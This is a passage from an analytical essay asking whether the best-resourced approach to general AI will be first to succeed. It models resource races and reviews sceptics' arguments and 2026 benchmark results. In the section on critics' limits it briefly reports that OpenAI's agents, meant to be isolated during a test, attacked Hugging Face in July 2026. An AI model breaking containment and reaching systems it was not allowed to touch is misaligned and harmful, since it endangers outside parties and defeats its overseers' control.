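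A made-up example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose all seven methods will succeed in 2060, and each has two requirements that will both be met that year. A forecaster estimates each of the fourteen dates separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten years. The model's date will then tend to be about five years too early. If each method has four requirements instead, the date will tend to be about a year too late. Whether the model's date is too early or too late therefore depends on how finely the forecaster happens to divide up the work.

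The bias toward early dates also affects predictions of which method will win, because the method that comes first in the model is disproportionately likely to be one whose difficulties the forecaster has underestimated.

The model also includes reasons to doubt that the methods' chances are independent. The hard paths hypothesis lowers the chances of both deep learning and evolutionary algorithms, since both need an environment that leads to general intelligence. The hypothesis is more likely if evolution had to get past a very improbable step between the first neurons and humans, or if intelligence can develop only in a body that acts in the world. Neuromorphic AI and brain emulation may depend on the same scanning technology. If small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level, the model raises the chances of several methods together, much like the easy world in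 the table of invented cases.

The methods may not stay separate either. Byrnes expects that if deep networks turn out to lack some essential ability, somebody will add another algorithm that has it.

### Methods that nobody has invented yet

The project had almost no evidence for the seventh row of its table. It counted six known kinds of method in the 65 years from 1956, when AI became a field, to 2021. Dividing six by 65, it estimated a yearly chance of about 9% that somebody will come up with a new one. It acknowledged that this treats every year as independent of the others, which is questionable.

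The count of six is uncertain. The project thought other reasonable lists would usually differ from its own by no more than a factor of two, which gives an annual rate of about 5% to 18%. The twelve paths in *Shots on Goal* would put the rate at the top of that range. Even if everyone agreed on six, a count that small could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 3% and 20%.

The rate is probably not steady either. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and written chains of reasoning in 2024. That is again six in roughly seventy years, but none came between 1967 and 2010. At a constant 9% a year, the chance of no landmarks in a given 43-year stretch would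 be only about 2%. This is a rough check, because Alexander chose his landmarks with hindsight and most are improvements within one approach rather than new kinds of method, but it suggests that ideas come in bursts. Ilya Sutskever also divides the field's history into periods, and calls 2012 to 2020 "the age of research" in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

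An estimate of 9% a year implies a 25% chance of a new method within three years, which matches Alexander's forecast for an advance as large as the transformer. But the project's methods differ from each other as much as deep learning differs from brain emulation, so his forecast for an advance as large as deep learning is a fairer comparison. He gives that a 25% chance within five years, while 9% a year implies 38%. The project's estimate is therefore somewhat high by his reckoning.

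Developments since 2021 provide little further evidence. AMI and Ineffable fit under deep learning, and Chollet's company fits under hybrids, so none of the start-ups discussed above adds an eighth row to the table. But even with a 9% chance of a new method each year, there was a 62% chance that none would appear in five years.

There are arguments for adjusting the figure in either direction. Alexander points out that the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and that AI systems may start to contribute ideas of their own. But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, if it has one. Byrnes, who thinks such an algorithm exists, guesses that general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds "who knows really".

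Whatever the right figure is, it is the chance that somebody will propose a method, and most proposals may not work. If a new method had the same 20% chance of being viable as the approaches in the invented example, viable ones would appear at a rate of about 1.8% a year, which gives about a 17% chance of at least one within ten years. That is too high to ignore, but most of the competition would still be among known approaches.

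A new method would also need time to catch up. The MTAIR project suggested a delay of perhaps twenty years, so an idea from 2030 would be unlikely to produce general AI before 2050. Multi-layer networks took even longer, appearing on Alexander's list 43 years before modern deep learning. Alexander expects a much shorter delay now that the data centres exist. He thinks that if progress with language models stalled, the leading laboratories would need only a few months to try proposals they already had.

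## How resources turn into a chance of being first

If a leading laboratory moved its data centres to a new idea within months, a poorly resourced approach would become a well-resourced one. Premise 2, that more resources mean a better chance of being first, doesn't specify how much this would improve the approach's chance. If a tenfold lead in resources raised that chance only from 50% to 51%, premise 2 would be true, but the resource argument would be almost useless.

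Two simple models help show how large the effect could be. In Model 1, success comes at random, at a rate that depends on resources. In Model 2, each approach needs a fixed but unknown amount of work. Both models assume that every approach is viable.

### Model 1: the same chance every day

The *success rate* of an approach is the chance per year that it succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. In Model 1 this rate never changes:

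h = a × rᵇ

Here h is the success rate and r is the approach's resources. The number a is the approach's *ease*, which is higher if the same resources give a higher success rate. The number b is the *returns exponent*. If b is 1, doubling the resources doubles the success rate. If b is 0.5, doubling the success rate takes four times the resources, and if b is 0, resources make no difference.

Suppose three equally easy approaches have 90, 9 and 1 units of resources, and b is 1. Their race is like a lottery with 365,000 tickets in a drum. The approaches own 90, 9 and 1 of the tickets, and the rest are blank. Somebody draws one ticket a day and puts it back. The first owned ticket drawn has a 90% chance of belonging to the approach with 90 units, whichever day it comes out, because the drum's contents never change. The other two approaches have chances of 9% and 1%.

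The same reasoning works for any number of approaches. Each one's chance of being first is its own success rate divided by the sum of all the success rates:

chance that approach i is first = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Economists have long used this formula to study patent races, in which firms compete for a reward that goes only to the first inventor. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that firms keep paying until one of them wins. With that change, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. Both models use the same formula for each firm's chance of winning. Model 1 takes budgets as given, although competition may raise or lower real budgets.

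If b is 0.5, the success rates in the example are proportional to the square roots of 90, 9 and 1, or about 9.5, 3 and 1. The chances of being first are then roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. The best-resourced approach is less than ten times as likely to be first as the least-resourced one, despite having 90 times the resources.

A difference in ease can cancel a lead in resources. If b is 1 and the leading approach has ten times the resources of its only rival, the rival must be ten times easier to have an even chance. If b is 0.5, it must be only about 3.2 times easier. People can estimate a lead in resources from company accounts, but nobody can measure the ease of an approach that has not yet succeeded.

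### A favourite that will probably lose

Suppose the favourite approach has 20 units of resources and faces 80 rivals with one unit each, and all the approaches are equally easy. If b is 1, the favourite has a 20% chance of being first and each rival has a 1% chance. The favourite is by far the most likely winner, but it has an 80% chance of losing.

If all approaches are equally easy and b is 1, an approach needs more than half of all resources to have a better than even chance of being first. If b is below 1, many small rivals are much harder to beat. Against ten rivals with equal resources, an approach needs ten times the resources of each rival to have an even chance if b is 1, and a hundred times if b is 0.5.

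When b is not 1, the favourite's chance also depends on how one groups its rivals. If b is 0.5, a favourite with 20 units has a 5% chance against eighty separate approaches with one unit each, but a 33% chance against a single approach with 80 units. If b is 1, its chance is 20% in both cases.

This is because diminishing returns apply within each approach. People working on the same approach may repeat each other's experiments or run out of promising things to try, and eighty groups with different ideas have less of this problem. So if b is below 1, treating all the alternatives as a single "everything else" underestimates their combined chance, unless those groups are all working on the same thing.

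### When past work counts

Oddly, experience does not improve a team's chances in Model 1. A team that has worked on a problem for twenty years is as likely to solve it tomorrow as an equally funded team that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls such races memoryless. In his own model, a firm's success rate depends on its current R&D and its accumulated knowledge, some of which may fade, for example when staff leave.

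Suppose a unit of stored knowledge and a unit of current effort add equally to the success rate. Two teams each put in 10 units of effort a year, but the second also has 20 units of stored knowledge. The second team's success rate is then three times the first's, although their budgets are the same. Current spending can therefore be a poor measure of a lead if one approach is much older than another.

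Economists disagree about what a head start does to later spending. In Doraszelski's model, the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, partly because the leader can rely on the knowledge it already has. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes an opposite case, in which even a tiny head start keeps the follower out. In this case, only experience counts, each firm works at a fixed pace, and both would lose money if they raced to the end.

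### Model 2: a fixed but unknown amount of work

Luck may also matter less than in Model 1. Perhaps each approach needs a fixed amount of work and succeeds once people have done it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* covers problems of this kind, such as fusion power and machine superintelligence, where people don't know the required effort even to within a factor of ten.

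Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that, within some plausible range, every doubling of the total effort is equally likely to bring success. If the range is 1 to 100 units, for example, the required effort is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Here k, the number of powers of ten the range covers, is 2. The even spread is an assumption made in ignorance of how hard problems are, and Cotton-Barratt offers it as a crude approximation that is easy to work with.

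Suppose two approaches have the same range of possible difficulty, and one always has ten times the resources of the other. The better-resourced approach loses only if it turns out to be more than ten times as hard as its rival.

To find the chance of this, draw a square. The horizontal position of a point is the difficulty of the leader's task and the vertical position is the difficulty of the rival's, both in powers of ten, so each side has length k. If the two difficulties are independent, every point in the square is equally likely. The leader loses at the points where its own difficulty is more than one power of ten above the rival's. These points form a right-angled triangle in one corner, with two sides of length k − 1. The area of the triangle is (k − 1)²/2 and that of the square is k², so:

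chance that the leader is first = 1 − (k − 1)² / (2k²)

The leader's chance is 87.5% for k = 2 and about 65% for k = 6. As k grows, this chance falls towards 50%, which is what it would be without any lead.

Wide uncertainty weakens the resource argument because the difficulties may differ by far more than the budgets. If one task could easily be a thousand times as hard as the other, a tenfold lead in resources will often not matter. Larger leads still help. With k = 6, a hundredfold lead gives a 78% chance of being first, and a thousandfold lead gives 87.5%.

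Cotton-Barratt calls a problem very uncertain if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. In Model 2, that corresponds to a k of at least 3.3, so a leader with ten times the resources would have at most a 76% chance of being first. General AI seems to meet this standard, because the MTAIR project's comparisons for computing power differ widely.

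The same thing happens in Model 1 if people are unsure how easy each approach is. With b at 1 and two equally easy approaches, the one with ten times the resources has a 91% chance of being first. If its rival is equally likely to be a hundred times easier or a hundred times harder, that chance falls to about 54%.

Uncertainty about how hard general AI is overall does not lower the best-resourced approach's chance of being first. Suppose nobody knows whether general AI needs a billion dollars or a quadrillion, but every approach needs about the same amount. An approach with ten times the resources of any other then wins every time, because it finishes the work first. Only differences in difficulty between approaches matter, and these are smaller if all the approaches depend on the same unsolved problems.

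Model 2 also gives a different result for the favourite with 20 units and eighty small rivals. If k is 2, the favourite has a 66% chance of being first, compared with 20% in Model 1, because there is a 65% chance that its task is no more than twenty times as hard as the easiest possible task. In that case, it finishes before any rival could. If k is 6, its chance is only 23%. Having far more resources than each rival can therefore give the favourite a better than even chance, but only if the range of possible difficulties is fairly narrow.

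Past spending also affects the chance that the next unit of spending will succeed. If people have put z units into an approach without success, and success could plausibly take up to y units in total, Cotton-Barratt puts that chance at 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose y is a million units. If the leader has used 1,000 units, its next unit has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of succeeding. For a rival that has used only 10 units, the chance is about 1 in 115. So if the leader now spends a hundred times as much as the rival each year, its success rate is only about 1.7 times as high, because it has already tried the cheap possibilities without success.

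The formula fails if part of the work is predictable. Brain emulation, for example, needs scanners that don't yet exist, so it has almost no chance of success until somebody builds them, however little people have spent on it so far.

### Estimates of the returns exponent

Nobody can measure the exponent for general AI because nobody has built it. Economists have measured a related effect, that of research effort on steady progress.

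One reason to expect an exponent of 1 is that twice as many scientists should have about twice as many ideas. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses this reasoning to motivate its model, which has the number of AI researchers as one of its inputs. The reasoning works best if the scientists don't duplicate each other's work.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is probably the best-known study of research productivity. It compared growth in various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers behind it, and found that research effort was rising while progress per researcher fell. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

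Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder progress becomes as a field advances, whereas b is about how much a larger effort helps at a given moment, so their result doesn't show that b is low. A team with ten times the staff could have ten times the chance of making the next discovery even if that discovery is much harder than the last. But their result matters when a mature approach competes with a young one. If the leader were as far along as chipmaking is now, and its rival were where chipmaking was in the early 1970s, the leader would need about 18 times as many researchers to improve at the same pace.

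The standard equation for research progress separates these two effects. λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on current effort, and β (beta) describes how quickly further progress gets harder. Lambda is the closer match to b. If two teams start from nothing, have steady budgets and must reach the same level of quality, the time each team needs is inversely proportional to its effort raised to the power λ.

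Estimates of lambda for software vary widely. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.14 for money. It starts from an estimate of 0.4 for human labour on the chess program Stockfish, where the data were unusually good, and multiplies this by 0.35 because research work grows less than proportionally with spending. At 0.35, doubling the budget raises the amount of work by only 27%. The highest value it includes is 1. For a single approach, 0.14 may be too low, since a well-funded approach can hire people away from its rivals.

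*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A lambda above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which would be surprising if researchers often duplicate each other's work.

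There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so better chips may have produced some of the progress attributed to researchers. The 90% ranges for the ratio of lambda to beta are also wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 in the three areas. Ho and Whitfill consider the data shaky and want laboratories to run experiments.

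*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same ratio by comparing two growth rates. The computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls to about a third each year, and the paper assumes that research effort triples each year, partly because staff numbers and chips at the leading companies have grown at about that pace. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a ratio of about 1. The paper also mentions an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1. A ratio of 1 does not determine lambda, because lambda and beta could both be 1 or both be 0.5.

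If lambda is a fair stand-in for b, Model 1 gives these chances for three equally easy approaches with 90, 9 and 1 units of resources:

| Returns exponent | Origin of the number | Approach with 90 units | Approach with 9 units | Approach with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | *GATE*, for money | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.4 | Labour on Stockfish | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.5 | Invented example | 70% | 22% | 7% |
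| 1 | Highest value in *GATE* | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

The leader is the likeliest winner in every row, but at 0.14 it doesn't have an even chance, despite having 90% of the resources.

A more realistic lead gives a similar spread. If the four start-ups spread their money over three years, OpenAI would have an 18-fold lead over them. Treating the four as one rival whose approach is as easy as OpenAI's, OpenAI's chance of beating it would be 60% at an exponent of 0.14 and 95% at an exponent of 1. The assumption of equal ease is made up, so neither number is a forecast.

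*Cash breeds Success* provides some more direct evidence that money helps to win races. It examines pharmaceutical patents awarded in the United States between 1975 and 1999, and finds that a firm was more likely to win a patent race if it held more cash and if its rivals held less. This supports premise 2, but drug companies racing for the same patent often use similar methods. Approaches to general AI can differ much more in how easy they are, which gives a poorly resourced rival a better chance of winning.

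Even a high exponent may not hold for very large budgets. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and adding people doesn't speed up an experiment that takes three months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this limit as a separate factor in its analysis of AI progress. If b is 1 but an approach can't use more than 20 units at once, the leader with 90 units has a 67% chance of being first, and the approach with 9 units has a 30% chance.

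### Spillovers

Both models assume that work on one approach doesn't help any other. In practice it can, which is called a *spillover*. Suppose the leader has 90 units, its two rivals have 9 and 1, and b is 1. If a tenth of the leader's work is equally useful to each rival, the rivals have the equivalent of 18 and 10 units. Their combined chance of being first rises from 10% to about 24%. If more than about 44% of the leader's work helps both rivals in this way, the leader's chance falls below 50%.

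A published result that saves each rival the same amount of work helps the poorest most, as in this example, but a tool that makes everyone 50% more productive leaves all the chances in Model 1 unchanged. AI coding assistants may be more like the tool. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If researchers on every approach benefit equally, no approach gains an advantage. But a company will increase its own approach's lead if it keeps its best assistant to itself, or if its assistant is better at improving language models than at neuroscience.

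Spillovers also help the leader when it can adopt its rivals' ideas, as Clune expects the manual path to do with his.

### Minimum sizes

An approach may also need a certain amount of resources before it has any real chance. Loury's model allows for this, since each extra dollar can at first add more to a firm's success rate than the last. Diminishing returns set in only after the firm reaches a certain size.

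A strict minimum on resources can greatly change the favourite's chance of being first. In the example with eighty small rivals and b at 1, the favourite with 20 units has a 20% chance. If no approach can succeed with less than 2 units, none of the eighty rivals can succeed, and the favourite is certain to be first. In the example with 90, 9 and 1, a minimum of 5 units would exclude only the smallest approach and raise the leader's chance from 90% to 91%.

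Advances in deep learning seem to help large developers more than small ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when trained with little. A small laboratory could therefore have tested it and decided it wasn't worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first stage of training improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, that would be a gain of almost a hundredfold for the largest developers and less than eightfold for small ones.

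A group with few chips might make up for them by hiring more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, clever researchers without chips will be stuck. But if researchers can predict from small experiments what will work at large scale, as they already do in some cases, an approach with few resources can show its promise without many chips.

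The minimum may also differ between approaches. For Byrnes's favoured route, it is only about one gaming graphics card, if he is right. Where the minimum is high, a small group with a convincing result may be able to use an investor's chips, as Ineffable could use Google's.

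## Whether the best-resourced approach can produce general AI at all

Both models of the race assumed that every approach is viable, so they left out premise 3, that the best-resourced approach can produce general AI. The resource argument depends most on this premise, which is also the hardest to check.

### Possible and affordable

An approach that could produce general AI in principle may still need more resources than people have, and it would then lose to any rival they could carry out. The resource argument therefore requires the best-resourced approach to be practicable too, so Vishal's 2018 condition, that the approach could produce general AI "in principle", was too weak. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, observed that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and that flying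 pigs are possible in principle too.

Some defences of deep learning, such as those based on universal approximation theorems, show only that it might be viable. In a standard version, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some neural network with a single hidden layer matches the function to within that margin on every input. So if human thinking amounts to such a function, a network can approximate it as closely as we like.

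The theorem puts no limit on how large the network may need to be. For example, a questionnaire with 300 yes-or-no questions can be completed in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. A network with one neuron for each possible completed form can follow any rule that sorts the forms into two piles, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Even when a network of reasonable size could perform a task, training may never find that network. A cryptographic hash function turns a message into a code by a fixed recipe. A short program can carry out the recipe, so a moderately large network can too. But as far as anyone knows, you couldn't train a network to do this from examples of messages and codes. Changing one letter of the message changes the whole code, so a nearly correct recipe scores no better than a completely wrong one, and training gets no signal about which small adjustments would bring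 the network closer to the right recipe.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts objections to language models by the limit they rely on. A critic might believe that no computer could produce human-level language, that a computer would take impossibly long to do so, that a network couldn't learn it from a practical amount of data, that a network couldn't represent it, or that language isn't a matter of computation. Many of the objections concern learning, including some that seem to be about a more fundamental limit. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether current deep learning can produce human-level language in practice.

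### How doubt changes the odds

In the example with 90, 9 and 1 units of resources and a returns exponent of 1, the leader has a 90% chance of being first if every approach is viable. Now suppose that the leader has only a 50% chance of being viable, while its two rivals certainly are. (These odds are invented, and from here on a viable approach in the examples is also a practicable one.)

If the leader is viable, the chances are 90%, 9% and 1%, as before. If it isn't, the approach with 9 units has nine tenths of the remaining resources, so its chance is 90% and the smallest approach's is 10%. Averaging the two cases gives the leader 45%, the approach with 9 units 49.5% and the smallest 5.5%. The leader is therefore slightly less likely to win than its nearest rival, despite having ten times the resources.

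To be the most likely winner, the leader needs a chance p of being viable that satisfies:

0.9p > 0.09p + 0.9(1 − p)

This works out at about 53%. For a better than even chance of winning, it needs about 56%.

The example understates the leader's chances because it assumes that its rivals would work, which nobody can be certain of. If each of the three approaches independently has a 50% chance of being viable, there is a 12.5% chance that none is. If at least one is, the leader has a 54% chance of being first, against 30% and 16% for the others. The leader's advantage depends on how doubtful its approach is compared with its rivals'. An objection that applies equally to every approach, such as the claim that no machine can think, makes general AI less likely without helping any rival.

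### What the date of arrival reveals

Suppose the three approaches, if viable, have success rates of 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% a year. As before, the rivals are certainly viable and the leader has a 50% chance of being viable. If the combined rate of the viable approaches is a constant h, the chance that at least one succeeds within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Over ten years, that is about 63% if the leader is viable and 9.5% if it isn't.

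If the leader is viable in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds, general AI arrives within ten years in about 316 of those 500, and the leader builds it in 284. In the other 500, it arrives within ten years in only about 48, and a rival always builds it. The leader therefore builds it in 284 of the 364 worlds where it arrives within ten years, or 78%.

The remaining 636 worlds go ten years without general AI. Only 184 of them have a viable leader, so the chance that the leader is viable falls from 50% to 29%. If a viable approach should succeed quickly, each year without success lowers the chance that the approach is viable.

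| Invented example | Leader is first | Approach with 9 units is first | Approach with 1 unit is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever general AI arrives | 45% | 49.5% | 5.5% |
| If it arrives within ten years | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| If it arrives only after ten years | 26% | 67% | 7% |

Someone who expects general AI in five years therefore has a better reason to plan for the leading approach than someone who expects it in 2070. The resource argument has no bearing on when general AI will arrive, but beliefs about timing affect how far one should rely on the argument.

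The calculation assumes constant success rates, but budgets have grown enormously. If the success rate is proportional to resources, a year without success at a hundredth of today's resources is only about a hundredth as much evidence against deep learning as one at today's level. The years since 2012 are therefore weak evidence that deep learning can't produce general AI, but another ten without success at today's budgets would be much stronger evidence. Other evidence could outweigh the passage of time, such as a proof that the approach must fail or a run of results that it shouldn't have been able to achieve.

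### An attempted proof of failure

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have such a proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people might show any of |Bₛ| behaviours in situation s, out of |B| possible behaviours, the program has to satisfy:

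chance that its behaviour is human-like ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The claim is that this problem is *intractable*, which roughly means that the work it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n and soon becomes infeasible. The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples, each a string of n zeros and ones with a yes-or-no label. You are guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable, under assumptions that most of his field accepts.

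Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could feed it the puzzle's examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat a coin toss, the labels would be predictable, and if none did, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys".

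*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The proof needs a method that works on the puzzle's examples, which can come from any source that a fast program could imitate. Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is much more orderly. Recorded chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could exploit this kind of order and still be useless on the puzzle.

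Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to the photographs in ImageNet, a collection researchers use to test image recognition, instead of to human behaviour. The mathematics stays the same, and the proof now implies that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

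Van Rooij and colleagues think the real task is at least as hard as the one they analyze, because they give Dr. Ingenia every advantage. Guerzhoy replies that their version is harder in one respect, because it requires success on every possible source of examples.

One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy argues that this would make learning easier if the data included the written steps, and that without them the task becomes artificial, like predicting coded messages from data with the key removed. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved the opposite. The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof.

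A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues more broadly that complexity theory is of no practical use for understanding the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general, deterministic solutions. The objection about generality applies here, but the one about determinism doesn't, since the proof also covers methods that use chance and often fail.

Guerzhoy also argues against anyone who thinks that minds are physical but that no physical process could produce human-level language without an impossible amount of computation. Evolution produced human-level language, so either the standard assumptions about which problems are intractable are wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Ngo's point that only intelligent creatures can ask how they came to exist keeps the second possibility open, but it is hard to believe.

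Even a correct proof wouldn't weaken the resource argument much. A general AI has to do the work people do, which doesn't require behaving like them. The proof would also count against any approach that learns from human behaviour, whoever funds it.

### What researchers told the AAAI

Sceptics more often appeal to expert opinion, especially a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the society's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people whose main affiliation was academic and 19% from people in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of respondents were students.

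The most commonly cited result is that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would produce AGI. The meaning of this result depends heavily on what they imagined being scaled. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes it as "current approaches", while The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to "existing AI systems", which sounds narrower. On either description, the question is about making something bigger. Someone who expects the first general AI to be a large neural network with a better memory could answer "very unlikely" and still think that current deep learning will produce general AI first.

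The survey is therefore compatible with the Metaculus forecasters' median of 95% for deep learning, which included new architectures and training methods as well as larger models. That forecast is harder to reconcile with The Decoder's report that 60% of the survey's respondents expected human-like reasoning to require at least half symbolic methods. If they are right, the winning approach will combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and the neural network may be the less important part.

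The sample leans towards people who don't train the largest models, so many respondents may have known less than the leading laboratories about what those models could do. But people at the laboratories have a financial interest in the answer. The more serious problem is that the respondents answered before the results of 2026, so their answers can't show how they would interpret those results.

### Limits that critics have named

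In *The AI Race*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Sublime (2024) names several things that the best-resourced approach can't do, which makes the objection easier to assess. Sublime treats game-playing programs, image generators and chat assistants as evidence that neural networks are a poor basis for general AI, even though he or she expects deep learning to remain dominant for decades.

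One of these limits is that a network has fixed input and output formats, and changing them means retraining it. Sublime concludes that it is "absolutely impossible" for such a system to connect to other systems that it wasn't supposed to reach. That prediction failed. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test. Fixed formats don't rule out such connections. A keyboard also has a fixed set of keys, but someone who can type commands into a networked computer can reach many other machines.

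Sublime also argues that gradient descent needs an objective with a smooth mathematical form, which many complex tasks lack. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem. The network tries several answers, another process scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Training requires calculating how the network's probabilities respond to small adjustments to the network, but the score can be as abrupt as "won" or "lost". The Go programs that Sublime describes already learned this way.

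A related objection is that gradient descent cannot accommodate hard rules or symbolic structure. This no longer holds for what networks can produce, since language models now write programs and formal proofs, which are highly symbolic. But the objection still stands as a claim about how networks learn, because people wrote the software that runs the programs and checks the proofs.

Finally, Sublime argues that if you train the same architecture on the same problem repeatedly, improvement must eventually stop. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish the level at which improvement stops. A network could stop improving at Go long after it has overtaken every human player.

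François Chollet tried harder to make his objection testable. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because training on enough data can make a system skilled. He thought a better sign was how efficiently a system learns something new, and he designed the ARC puzzles to measure this. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all solvable by people, where it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself.

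When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the environment to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, gave 62.7%. The other harness let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing its *context*, the material available to the model as it works.

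The lower figure is the right one for comparing models. For premise 3, the higher figure matters too, because general AI can be a whole system, including any software around the network. By either figure, a gap that looked enormous in March had mostly closed within six months. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is general AI. Chollet's puzzles can expose a missing ability, but a system that solves them may lack others.

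Yann LeCun thinks that intelligence requires a model of how the world works and that language models don't have one, but there is no agreed test of this objection. Guerzhoy classifies it as an objection about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model but might not be able to learn one from text. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path". He is building neural networks himself, however, so deep learning may still produce general AI even if he is right that language models won't.

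The psychologist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, still disputes that the latest systems amount to general AI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Guerzhoy divides Marcus's argument into claims about what networks can represent and claims about what anyone could compute in a reasonable time. Both kinds of claim are stronger than LeCun's and harder to defend, because any limit on what networks can represent has to be reconciled with the universal approximation theorems. The older comparison of language models with *n-grams*, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words, has the same weakness. An n-gram model with a fixed window can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, but that doesn't show that other language models can't.

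Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI systems to look human-like in loose tests and fail strict ones, and they advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically. This is often good advice, but their prediction is almost impossible to refute because they don't specify a test that would be strict enough.

### What the results of 2026 add

The 2026 results include research-level mathematics as well as puzzles. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

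Those scores are for different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The faulty problems can hardly explain the low score in 2025. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the rest.

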